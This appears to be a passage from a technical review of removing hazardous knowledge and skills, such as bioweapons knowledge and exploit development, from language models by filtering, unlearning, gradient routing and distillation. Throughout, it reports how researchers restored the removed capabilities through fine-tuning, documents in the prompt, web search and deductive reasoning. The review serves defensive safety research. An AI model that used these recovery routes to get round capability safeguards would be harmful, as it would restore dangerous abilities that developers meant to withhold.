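### How long the ignorance lasts

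Anyone who has a model's weights can try to teach it the missing subject. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, until their medical loss matched that of the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many training tokens to reach that loss as the model unlearned with RMU. The model trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the one trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many.

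In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test that was closer to a real safety application. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, using a two-stage filter to try to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons.

1. A language model extracted a list of technical terms from about 24,000 biology papers. Any document containing at least two of these terms counted as suspicious.
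2. A small classifier read the suspicious documents and decided which to drop.

The stronger version did not use the classifier and removed every suspicious document, 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The weaker version used the classifier only in the final phase of training, where it reduced the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

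O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on the biology questions from WMDP, but found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at chance on that harder version. Outside biology, they showed no net loss in performance.

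The filtered models also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. That was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards added after training had withstood. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, resembles RMU in that it scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. It quickly failed after fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text, which taught the filtered models nothing dangerous. But the filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when it was in the prompt.

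O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with false information about biological threats, hoping to strengthen the effect. Fine-tuning on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores instead. The researchers suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

They concede that 300 million tokens is not very much, and argue that an attacker would mainly struggle to find good material. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. This obstacle is probably smaller in computer security, because much material is public and a program can check whether an attempted solution works.

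The measured durability of filtering depends heavily on the test. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated the medical experiment with models of up to about 1 billion weights. After document filtering, the model needed only 100,000 tokens of PubMed text, about 0.0005% of the training data, to match the unfiltered model's loss on such text. Part of that quick recovery may come from adapting to the style of medical papers, which lowers the loss before the model has learned much medicine. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models with questions, so their test was less sensitive to style.

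As well as filtering out medical documents, Glarou and Jaggi took one step after every 50 ordinary training steps to make the model worse at predicting some of those documents. The table gives their results for the largest model. The last two columns show how much higher the loss was than the unfiltered model's, before any fine-tuning on PubMed.

| Method | PubMed tokens needed to undo it | Loss on general text | Loss on biology questions |
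|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | −0.02 | +0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | +0.06 | +1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | +0.06 | +1.01 |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million | +0.01 | +0.59 |

Suppression's advantage over document filtering grew from 3-fold in the smallest model to 20-fold in the largest. But on medical questions, the suppressed model was no better protected than the token-filtered one by the end of a longer attack. Every method degraded biology more than general text. Programming is probably closer to exploit development than biology is to medicine, so training a model to predict exploit documents badly could also make it worse at predicting code.

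### Putting the knowledge where it can be deleted

Filtering fails when the classifier misses unwanted data. Gradient routing (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, *Gradient Routing*, 2024) is meant to reduce the harm from such mistakes. The model trains on the unwanted data, but the developer controls which weights that data can change, then deletes those weights.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes an improved version that divides the weights into a large general part, $\theta_{\text{retain}}$, and a small part set aside for the unwanted subject, $\theta_{\text{forget}}$. How the model trains on each example depends on that example's label.

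1. On text labelled as unwanted, the model uses all its weights, but only $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ changes.
2. On text labelled as wanted, the model runs with $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ set to zero, so the general part learns to work alone.
3. On text with no clear label, all the weights are active and all can change.

After training, the developer permanently sets $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ to zero. The method tolerates missed labels because of an effect called absorption. Once the small part has specialised in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject also changes mostly that part, so deleting it removes much of what the model learned from text the classifier missed.

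Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of performance on other subjects, the model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data. This was true whether the filter removed only biology articles or also those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The method needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million after RMU and 85 to 92 million after filtering. So the method gave a better trade-off than filtering between removing biology and keeping other abilities, but the removal was hardly any more durable.

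Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a model separate removable modules for virology, nuclear physics, cybersecurity and the programming language Lisp. Trusted users could have a module switched on while everyone else used the same model without it, so the developer would not need to keep a second, unedited model for penetration testers. Users could combine modules freely, and the method needed only one training run, while filtering would have needed five.

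Roland and colleagues report a compute ratio, which is the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. A ratio of 1 means that the model does as well as the fully trained ordinary model. With every label available, the modular model closely matched filtering. When they hid half of the labels, the ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for the modular model and 0.85 for filtering. Absorption evidently helped, but the drop in ability was still modest. Without the modules, the model predicted text in those subjects as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training.

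In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, removal worked better for larger models, with both modules and filtering. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models learn mostly general knowledge of language, which they can get from any text, while larger ones learn more that is specific to a subject.

In principle, the module would hold the skill-specific knowledge while programming stayed outside it. The general part is also active when the model trains on security text, so the module only has to learn what the general part can't already do. But removing the module would still leave every component ability in place. Text from the dual-use subjects also changed the general part about half the time, because this improved the retained skills. Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible by any method when wanted and unwanted abilities overlap a lot.

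*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the approach to reinforcement learning with an 8-billion-parameter model and to supervised fine-tuning with a 32-billion-parameter model. The reinforcement learning result is relevant to composite skills because models get much of their practice in combining abilities from that kind of training. However, the experiments targeted unintended behaviours rather than a skill built from abilities that the model had to keep.

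### Copying an unlearned model

A developer who has already trained a model can also remove knowledge by distillation, which means training a new model (the student) to imitate the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) first applies an unlearning method such as RMU to the teacher, then trains a student that starts from random weights. Knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights but no longer affects its answers should not reach the student.

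The experiments removed Korean from models that kept English, and removed arithmetic skills. The students trained on text from both the wanted and unwanted subjects, but learned only the teacher's predictions about it. According to Rathi and Radford, students can match a model trained only on harmless data. O'Brien and colleagues also describe the suppression as robust, although the models had at most 500 million weights and the attacks lasted at most 500 steps.

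Distillation thus makes shallow unlearning more like filtering, without requiring the developer to find every unwanted document. In these experiments, however, the student needed as many training steps as the original model. The student also copies the teacher's faults, so if unlearning made the teacher worse at programming, the student would be worse at it too.

### From bodies of facts to skills

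Most of these experiments removed bodies of knowledge. Medicine has its own vocabulary, and knowledge of a particular virus appears mainly in documents about viruses. Some biological data is even easier to separate. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants, out of its training data. Nobody can sort debugger manuals this way, because the same page helps both the attacker and the person fixing the bug.

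O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge from a small set of documents, and poorly for general tendencies such as toxic language. Exploit development fits neither description, because it combines rare, precise knowledge with the kind of method that Ruis and colleagues traced to many ordinary worked examples. Rathi and Radford similarly note that their classifier finds tokens related to a subject, but the tokens that build a capability may look unrelated. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless data that passes a filter.

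The closest evidence on skills comes from *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026). Marosi and Antal trained small language models on written records of chess games and withheld one skill, responding to check. A player in check must capture the attacking piece, block it or move the king. The skill depends on things a model can learn from other positions, such as how pieces move and which squares they attack.

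Some models trained only on games without checks. When shown the first check in a new game, they ranked the player's actual move above all other legal replies in 65% to 68% of cases, compared with 68% to 71% for fully trained models. Another model had replies to check in its input but wasn't trained to predict them. It could also pick out a good reply, but it put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check.

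Marosi and Antal describe what the other data contributes with a quantity called corpus support, $\tau$. If a filter leaves a fraction $f$ of the examples of a skill, the model performs as though it had kept a fraction

$$\frac{f+\tau}{1+\tau}$$

of them. Early in the chess training, $\tau$ was about 0.15, so a filter that missed 3% of the examples would leave the equivalent of 16%. Later, $\tau$ fell to about 0.015, and the same filter would leave the equivalent of 4%. This helps explain why filtering seems to work better in larger models, which get further in training. The formula predicted the results for check, and for country capitals in a model with 7 billion weights. For most other skills, it fitted well only after some adjustment.

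However, the same progress reduced the data needed to add the missing skill later. When Marosi and Antal restored the missing training to their most advanced chess models, the models needed less than 1% of the data required to learn the skill from the start, or 3% to 7.5% including a short warm-up without that data. As a control, they tried to teach an equally difficult but arbitrary rule, with the names of the moves scrambled. That took 2.4 to 16 times as much data, so the models had already learned much of what responding to check requires, rather than simply becoming faster learners.

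The recovered skill could be narrow. One model practised replying to attacks by knights, which no piece can block. It improved greatly on similar attacks but became slightly worse in positions where blocking was the only legal reply.

In these chess experiments, filtering was clearly more durable than unlearning, even though the other data had taught the models much of the skill. Models that had never had the skill needed 5 to 20 times as much data to acquire it as models that had learned it and then lost it, including through RMU.

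Marosi and Antal also removed 97% of the material on Rust, a programming language, from the training data of a model with 7 billion weights. On small programming tasks, 18% of its Rust code compiled, meaning the compiler accepted it as valid, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. After further training on unfiltered data, equal to 13% of the model's training tokens, the figures were 37% and 41%. But compiling is a low standard, since a valid program can still do the wrong thing. Like the earlier pruning experiments on Python, this one separated sibling skills rather than a composite skill from its components.

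No one appears to have published an experiment that filters security material out of a model's training data and then tests whether the model can develop exploits. Roland and colleagues came closest, but their cybersecurity data consisted of research papers, and they measured only how well the model predicted such text. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) includes a test on cybersecurity, but its method keeps hazardous sentences in the training data and puts a special marker in front of them so the model can learn to refuse more precisely.

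Filtering would probably slow a model most where exploit development depends on knowledge it couldn't easily work out, such as an obscure technique. Token filtering could remove the technique's name and description from a page while keeping the surrounding explanation of memory. The general method would be much harder to withhold, even if the developer also left security tasks out of reinforcement learning. When Marosi and Antal removed training on chess positions related to check, corpus support fell by 63%, compared with 19% and 33% for random removals. The equivalent for exploits would be to remove crash reports, lectures on memory errors and explanations of repaired bugs, but a model also needs those to learn to write safe software.

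## Can material in the prompt bring the skill back?

A language model can often do a task it never trained on if the prompt describes the task or shows a few examples of it. Researchers call this in-context learning. The weights stay the same, and the model has the new ability only while that text is in its context. For instance, a good model can usually play an invented card game straight away if the rules are in the prompt, because it can already read rules, keep track of cards and plan a move.

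After a developer removes a composite skill, the model keeps component abilities that include reading a technical document, reasoning about it and writing a program that follows it. A document in the prompt could therefore supply the skill-specific knowledge that the model lost through unlearning or never learned because of filtering.

### Tigers and zebras

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, use the word "ununlearning" for putting knowledge into a model through its context when the model has lost that knowledge or never had it. They divide knowledge into axioms, which are the smallest units, and theorems, which follow from axioms. Their example has six axioms and three theorems:

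$$\begin{aligned}\text{cat} &= \text{ear} \wedge \text{eye} \wedge \text{tail}\\ \text{tiger} &= \text{cat} \wedge \text{big} \wedge \text{striped}\\ \text{zebra} &= \text{big} \wedge \text{striped} \wedge \text{gallops}\end{aligned}$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". Suppose a developer wants a model that cannot reason about tigers, and deletes the concept perfectly. The model still knows what a cat is, and it needs "big" and "striped" to recognise zebras. A user can restore the concept by writing that a tiger is a big, striped cat. Deleting "cat" as well would hardly help, since the user could define that too. Deleting "striped" would work, but the model would then lose zebras.

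If $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ the model after unlearning and $\hat{X}$ the forbidden material, ununlearning succeeds when

$$\hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X}) \approx M(\hat{X}).$$

Even exact unlearning does not prevent this, because it at best produces a model that never trained on tigers, and the one-sentence definition works on that model too. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that the developer must also filter user inputs and model outputs for as long as the model is in use. They expect such filters to be imperfect, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context.

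The paper presents an argument but no experiments. The argument holds for a concept that a short definition fully captures, but no one-sentence definition could capture exploit development. How far the argument extends to skills depends on how much a model can learn from text in its prompt, and Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions alone are not enough for some tasks.

### An open-book exam

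O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea on their filtered models, which were trained without data on biological threats. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. The questions were meant to be answerable by experts without the abstract, but hard for non-experts without it and trivial with it. The filtered models scored close to chance when given only the question (the closed-book version). When they were also given the abstract (the open-book version), they scored close to the unfiltered model. The small remaining gap may mean that a model does best when it can combine the text with its own knowledge.

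Text that didn't contain the answer helped much less. In a separate test, O'Brien and colleagues put 16 worked questions before each new one. The filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered model, and they held up best on questions where the model must judge each answer without seeing the others. Worked questions show a model what the exam is like but don't supply facts about viruses they don't mention.

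The open-book test measured reading comprehension more than skill, since a non-expert could answer the questions from the abstract. The models were also weak. On the harder-to-guess WMDP biology questions, the unfiltered model scored 43% and one of the filtered models scored 34%, according to EleutherAI's web page for the unfiltered model, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. Neither model had post-training, so they did not follow instructions. A better model could presumably do more with a document than find an answer in it.

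O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the harmful information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model may add little. That is a fair point about facts, but much of the work in a composite skill begins after the reading, and the model can do that work for a user who couldn't. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could filter dual-use knowledge out of training and supply it through in-context learning, by giving only trusted users' sessions access to a database of it.

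### Edited models that can't use what they read

Models that have unlearned facts sometimes can't use them even when the prompt supplies them. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) made models forget facts about fictitious authors, then asked questions with those facts in the prompt. On the small model Gemma-2B-IT, six unlearning methods reduced the score on these questions by between 15.5% and 100%. With RMU, the score was close to zero, and one answer was a string of repeated syllables.

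This seems to guard against a dangerous skill better than filtering does, but it works by damaging reading, which is a component ability. A model that breaks down whenever its context mentions a memory error can't help an engineer who pastes in a crash report. Circuit breaking, which scrambles activations as RMU does, also stopped O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models from answering the open-book questions. However, none of their models withstood fine-tuning followed by the open-book test.

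Peng and colleagues treat the failure as a defect because people may have good reasons to ask about their own records after a developer has had to erase them. They added a training term that keeps the model's answers close to the original model's whenever the fact is in the prompt. With RMU, this raised the score on Gemma-2B-IT from below 0.05 to 0.99 out of 1. Across the methods they tried, it had little effect on how much the models could recall unaided. An edit that preserves the ability to use facts in the prompt this well probably doesn't protect against a document that supplies the missing knowledge.

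Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, placed worked questions and answers before WMDP questions on biology and computer security. In most cases this restored nothing, and it could lower scores. After RMU, Zephyr-7B scored 47% on harmless biology questions close to the removed subject, but only 25% when other such questions came first. The examples themselves may have triggered RMU's scrambling.

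The exception was ELM, which trains a model to avoid words that suggest expertise in the subject. Zephyr-7B scored 66% on the WMDP biology questions before unlearning and 27% after ELM, but 56% when ordinary school and college biology questions came first in the prompt. The ordinary questions are unlikely to have supplied the missing answers, so much of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. A prompt like this works only on a model that still has hidden knowledge, while a document that contains the missing knowledge can also work on a filtered model.

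### Models that search for themselves

In these tests, the researchers chose what the model read. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, instead gave unlearned models tools such as web search and database lookup. They tested the models on the benchmarks RWKU, which covers facts about public figures, and MUSE Books, which covers the contents of copyrighted books. The table gives results for NPO, a common unlearning method. A higher score means the answers contained more of the forgotten information.

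| Benchmark | Original model, no tools | Unlearned, no tools | Unlearned, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU | 57.7 | 44.6 | 68.6 |
| MUSE Books | 37.9 | 9.7 | 29.8 |

On public figures, the unlearned model with tools did better than the original model without tools, and not much worse than the original with tools, which scored 74.6.

Chen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to penalise the model for searching for the forgotten subject, and more heavily for revealing the answer. Its RWKU score with tools fell from 68.6 to 47.5, while its score on related facts it was supposed to keep fell from 60.6 to 55.8. This training teaches the model not to search, which is closer to refusal than inability. For exploit development, it would also be hard to decide which searches to penalise, because a programmer fixing a crash looks up much of the same material.

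Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, propose a standard for a whole agent $\mathcal{A}$, meaning a model together with its memory and tools:

$$\mathrm{Rec}_f(\mathcal{A}) = \sup_{c,\,\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q_f}\big[S_f(\tau_{\mathcal{A}}(x; c, \alpha))\big].$$

Here $x$ is a question about the removed knowledge, drawn from the set $Q_f$, $c$ indicates whether the agent has its memory and tools, and $\alpha$ is the way someone questions the agent. $\tau_{\mathcal{A}}$ is the agent's full record of work on the question, and $S_f$ measures how much of the removed knowledge appears in that record. The supremum, $\sup$, is the worst case. Unlearning succeeds if this worst case stays below a chosen threshold and the agent remains nearly as useful for everything else.

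Whether an agent meets this standard depends on what its tools can reach. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the searchable pages had no record of the forgotten authors, so the agent could not recover the facts by searching. An agent with access to the open web would have trouble meeting the standard for anything published there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also warns that online retrieval limits what changes to training can guarantee.

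### A manual and a compiler

Learning to do something from a manual is harder than looking up a fact. No one seems to have removed a composite skill from a model and then given it a manual for that skill. In the closest test, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (*Bridging the Knowledge Void*, 2026) asked models to program in Cangjie, a language that Huawei first released in June 2024. The models were good at programming in other languages, so they had the component abilities, but they lacked much of the skill-specific knowledge because very little public Cangjie code exists.

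The test used 155 short Python exercises adapted for Cangjie. Some versions let the model search the official documentation once or several times before answering. In the fullest version, it could browse the documentation, run code and correct its mistakes in up to 15 turns. The table gives the percentage of exercises solved.

| Model | No help | One search | Repeated searches | Documentation and running code |
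|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3% | 40% | 47% | 63% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 46% | 53% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 59% | 66% | 82% |

The documentation alone made a large difference, and so did practice. When Shen and colleagues let Qwen3-Max keep the documentation but stopped it from running code, its score fell from 74% to 54%.

This is good evidence that a capable model can acquire missing skill-specific knowledge from a manual. But Cangjie was only unfamiliar to these models, not unlearned, and an unlearning method that damages reading might have blocked the improvement. The exercises were also short, and a good model can already solve them in Python, so it mainly needed the manual to learn how to write a familiar solution in a new notation. In exploit development, working out the solution is usually a much larger part of the job.

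*CL-bench* (2026) tests learning from a wider range of material, including operation manuals and research papers. Its 1,899 tasks require knowledge that models did not get from pretraining, and some involve carrying out a procedure. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that twelve methods for helping models learn from this material gave limited gains over putting the full text in the prompt. Elaborate ways of presenting a manual may therefore help little more than including its full text.

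The effect depends on whether the material shows the whole skill or only its parts. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* tested twelve open models, most of them now old, on tasks that combine two simple operations, such as replacing words with their opposites and swapping their order. Examples of the combined task helped, but examples of the separate operations usually made performance worse. Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% as the number of these separate examples rose from 2 to 30 per operation. The models often carried out one operation and ignored the other. So many documents that each explain one part of a skill may help a weak model less than a single worked example of the whole skill.

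### What documents leave out

Material in the prompt can restore a skill only if someone has that material to put there. No prompt can include an unpublished technique unless the user already knows it, and a user who has a complete working exploit hardly needs a model to write the same one. The risk is greatest with documents that explain too little for the user to act on but enough for a model with strong component abilities.

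Some of what an expert knows may not be in any document. Written accounts of technical work tend to describe the approach that succeeded and leave out the failed attempts and the small judgements about when to give up on an idea, so more reading won't supply these. A model may be able to compensate with habits from other long programming tasks, or by running code and seeing what happens, as the models did with Cangjie. Neither is much help with a laboratory procedure that depends on how a sample looks or feels.

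Agents now find documents for themselves, so the user may need to know only the goal, without having the material. But searching well still takes some knowledge. Shen and colleagues note that models have trouble wording searches about a language whose terms they don't know. Without a search tool that matches meanings instead of exact words, Qwen3-Max's score fell to 54%, the same as when it couldn't run code. A model that never learned a technique's name might have similar trouble finding it. An agent could also get a missing part from another model that still has it.

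A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict which pages the model's agents read and check what they retrieve. Once the weights are public, whoever deploys the model chooses its tools and what it reads.

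## Can the model recover what was removed by reasoning?

A model may be able to work out what was removed from what it still knows, even without a document to read. Most research on this concerns facts, because logic defines exactly when one fact follows from others.

### Facts that follow from other facts

Suppose a developer makes a model forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model still knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier, anyone who extracts those two facts can infer the third, assuming Wyatt isn't Camila's stepchild. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024), which gives this example, calls unlearning superficial if it removes only the target fact, and deep if the target no longer follows from the facts that remain.

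Let $K$ be the facts the model knows, $U$ the facts a method removes, and $R$ a set of rules such as

$$(X, \text{husband}, Z) \wedge (Y, \text{father}, Z) \rightarrow (X, \text{child}, Y).$$

The deductive closure $\Omega(K,R)$ contains $K$ and everything that follows from it by applying the rules any number of times. A method deeply unlearns the target $k$ if

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R).$$

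Deleting every fact would satisfy this, so Wu and colleagues also define a minimal version. A set of removed facts is minimal if putting back any one of them would make the target deducible again. Suppose the model knows four facts:

- $k$: Camila's child is Wyatt.
- $f$: Wyatt's father is Xavier.
- $h$: Camila's husband is Xavier.
- $w$: Xavier's wife is Camila.

Suppose also that a second rule infers a husband from a wife. Removing $k$ and $f$ is enough. If the developer removes $k$ and $h$ instead, the model can infer $h$ from $w$, and then $k$ from $h$ and $f$, so the developer must remove $w$ as well. Both $\{k,f\}$ and $\{k,h,w\}$ are therefore minimal, although the second contains one more fact. In a larger family, forgetting one relationship deeply can mean removing more than ten facts.

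Wu and colleagues measure success with two scores. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set it came closest to:

$$\text{Recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}.$$

Accuracy is the share of all other facts that the model still knows. Partial recall can be misleading, because a method that removed only $k$ and $h$ would have a recall of two thirds, yet the target would be as easy to deduce as before.

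The researchers invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules. They fine-tuned four models on the facts, then used four unlearning methods to remove 55 target facts, one at a time. No method reached 0.8 on both scores with any model. The best result came from gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the target text badly. When recall was at least 0.8, which is a lenient threshold, Llama2-7b kept only 77% of the other facts.

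The damage was mostly to facts closely related to the target. With gradient ascent on the two larger models, accuracy stayed above 80% for facts such as birthplaces and jobs but was about 60% for family relationships. Superficially removing just the target did little harm.

### Six routes to one fact

The family test checks whether the model still has the supporting facts, then uses the rules to combine them. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead asked models questions that depend on a removed fact without stating it. For example, if the removed fact is that Louis Joseph was a French citizen, the question might ask on which continent he held citizenship.

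They wrote questions of six logical types and tested six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The facts came from Wikidata, a public database, and from the Harry Potter books. Their main measure, forget quality, is

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}},$$

so 100% means that the model lost every answer, and a negative figure means that it improved. The table shows three of the methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

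| Type of question | How it reaches the fact | Gradient ascent | NPO | Attention-Shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Asks for the fact | 72.0% | 71.9% | 5.8% |
| Hypothetical syllogism | Follows a chain of facts | 82.8% | 60.6% | −16.3% |
| Modus ponens | Applies a general rule to one case | 76.7% | 63.0% | −54.8% |
| Leibniz's law | Uses another name for the same thing | 69.1% | 59.9% | 61.5% |
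| Conjunctive composition | Combines several conditions | 74.7% | 44.3% | 72.5% |
| Disjunctive syllogism | Rules out the alternatives | 33.3% | 31.4% | 71.0% |
| Modus tollens | Reasons back from a false consequence | 88.6% | 26.8% | −43.9% |

A test with only direct questions would have made NPO look much more thorough than it was. Earlier benchmarks with multi-step questions mostly used chains of facts, which would also have missed NPO's weakness on modus tollens. No single type of reasoning was hardest to suppress for every method. Some of the weakness on disjunctive syllogism may come from the questions, since ruling out alternatives leaves fewer answers to guess from.

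The benchmark is better evidence of hidden knowledge than of deduction, because many of its questions need the removed fact as a premise. They don't test whether the model can rebuild that fact from others. For example, the model needs a person's citizenship to name the continent. A right answer therefore suggests that the citizenship is still somewhere in the weights, or that the model learned the continent separately.

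Qian and colleagues also found that methods that removed the target knowledge well tended to weaken the model's reasoning. On the Wikidata questions with the same Llama model, PALU had a forget quality of 93%, but the model kept only half of its score on Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. RMU preserved 99% of that score but removed little of the target knowledge.

### Cutting the supporting facts

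If a developer can find the facts that support a target, removing a few of them may be enough. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a three-stage method called DUMIC.

1. Search. Start from the subject of the target fact and ask the model for related people and things, then for things related to those, until a path reaches the object. An interpretability tool adds candidates that appear in the model's middle layers but not in its answers.
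2. Select. Have a language model check that each path really implies the target. Then use multiple-choice questions to check that the model being edited knows every fact on the path.
3. Sever. Choose a set of facts that breaks every path at the lowest total cost, and remove it along with the target, using any ordinary unlearning method.

The cost of removing a fact $t$ is the model's confidence in it, $u(t)$. The chosen set is

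$$C^* = \arg\min_{C} \sum_{t \in C} u(t),$$

where $C$ ranges over the sets that break every path found. In the paper's example, the target is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. This follows from Arthur being the father of both, and also from Molly being the mother of both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's confidence is 0.9 and 0.6 in the two facts about Arthur, and 0.8 and 0.7 in the two about Molly. The cheapest cut removes the weaker fact from each pair, at a cost of 1.3. Removing all four would cost 3.0.

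The DUMIC tests used the 100 Harry Potter facts with the most supporting paths for each model. The table gives results with gradient ascent. The first score measures how far the model's confidence in the supporting paths fell, and the second counts nearby facts on which its answer stayed the same.

| Model | Facts removed | Support weakened | Nearby answers unchanged | Big-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
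| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 79.9% | 88.5% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all support | 96.3% | 70.7% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and the cut | 92.6% | 74.5% | 88.6% |
| Gemma4-31B-Base | Targets only | 55.2% | 88.8% | 74.0% |
| Gemma4-31B-Base | Targets and all support | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma4-31B-Base | Targets and the cut | 69.0% | 90.5% | 69.8% |

On Gemma, removing all the support broke the model. The cut avoided this but produced much weaker forgetting. On Qwen, the cut was nearly as thorough as removing all the support, but it changed the model's answers on a quarter of the nearby facts.

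The method also worked less well as the number of targets grew. With Qwen, support weakened by an average of 99% for 50 targets, 92% for 100 and 73% for 200 across five unlearning methods. This may be partly because the search missed more paths for the additional targets. A developer trying to remove everything that supports a skill would have far more than 200 targets.

### When the reasoning trace gives the answer away

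A model's reasoning trace can reveal removed knowledge before the model answers. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied RMU to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason. Its accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 62% to 31%, but in 20% of cases the trace still contained relevant knowledge, ruled out a wrong option or supported the right one. This happened in 31% of cases for a similar model with 14 billion parameters. These counts don't distinguish remembering an answer from working it out.

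The researchers' own method, R2MU, extends RMU's scrambling to the trace. It divides each passage of the forget set into $N$ segments and prompts the model to reason about each one, which produces traces $r_1, \dots, r_N$. It then pushes the model's internal representation of those traces towards the same kind of meaningless target that RMU uses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unthink}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\| M_\theta(r_i) - c\,\mathbf{u} \big\|_2^2\Big].$$

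To protect reasoning in general, R2MU keeps the representations of worked mathematical solutions close to those of the original model $\theta_o$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoT}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\| M_\theta(r) - M_{\theta_o}(r) \big\|_2^2\Big].$$

The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} + \alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{unthink}} + \beta\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoT}}$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two added terms. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model. "Reasoning" is the average score on two mathematics tests and one test of advanced science.

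| Version | Traces that leak | WMDP | Reasoning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.5% | 61.8% | 52.7% | 53.0% |
| RMU | 19.7% | 30.7% | 49.5% | 46.0% |
| R2MU without protection | 1.0% | 32.4% | 0.0% | 45.6% |
| R2MU | 1.0% | 30.9% | 52.6% | 46.4% |

Without the protective term, the model solved none of the reasoning problems, although its MMLU score was nearly the same as RMU's. In the larger model, R2MU without the term cut the reasoning score from 65.7% to 16.9%, while the protected version lowered it only to 63.0%.

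Mathematics is easy to protect here because a worked equation looks little like a discussion of hazardous material. Debugging would probably be harder to protect when exploit development is removed, because the two added terms would pull similar representations in opposite directions. The researchers did not test programming, so this is a conjecture.

### Broken traces and polite refusals

Irrelevant text, including gibberish, also counts as a success in R2MU's low leakage rate. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) tested R2MU on R-TOFU, a benchmark of questions and reasoning traces about fictitious authors. On 95% to 100% of questions about the forgotten authors, the model's reasoning collapsed. The model typically repeated fragments, never ended its trace and gave no answer.

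Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GUARD*, saw similar failures. They argue that methods of this kind specify what the model must not say and leave open how it should continue. With R2MU, they found that the disturbance spread from the trace into the point where the answer should begin. Their method, GUARD, trains the model on a replacement:

1. Ask the model about the forgotten material and record what it writes.
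2. Have a language model rewrite each trace so that it turns to uncertainty and ends in a refusal.
3. With the weights frozen, train a short sequence of extra input vectors that makes the model write this way, while leaving its answers to other questions alone.
4. Train the model's weights to produce the same behaviour without the extra input.

REDaCT leaves the weights unchanged. A small classifier checks the reasoning trace sentence by sentence. At the first sentence that reveals material the model was meant to forget, the system discards the rest and inserts a trained vector that steers the model towards a refusal.

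Each study compared its method with R2MU on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, after removing 5% of the authors. Higher forgetting scores are better. The studies evaluated the output differently, so the GUARD and REDaCT figures are only roughly comparable.

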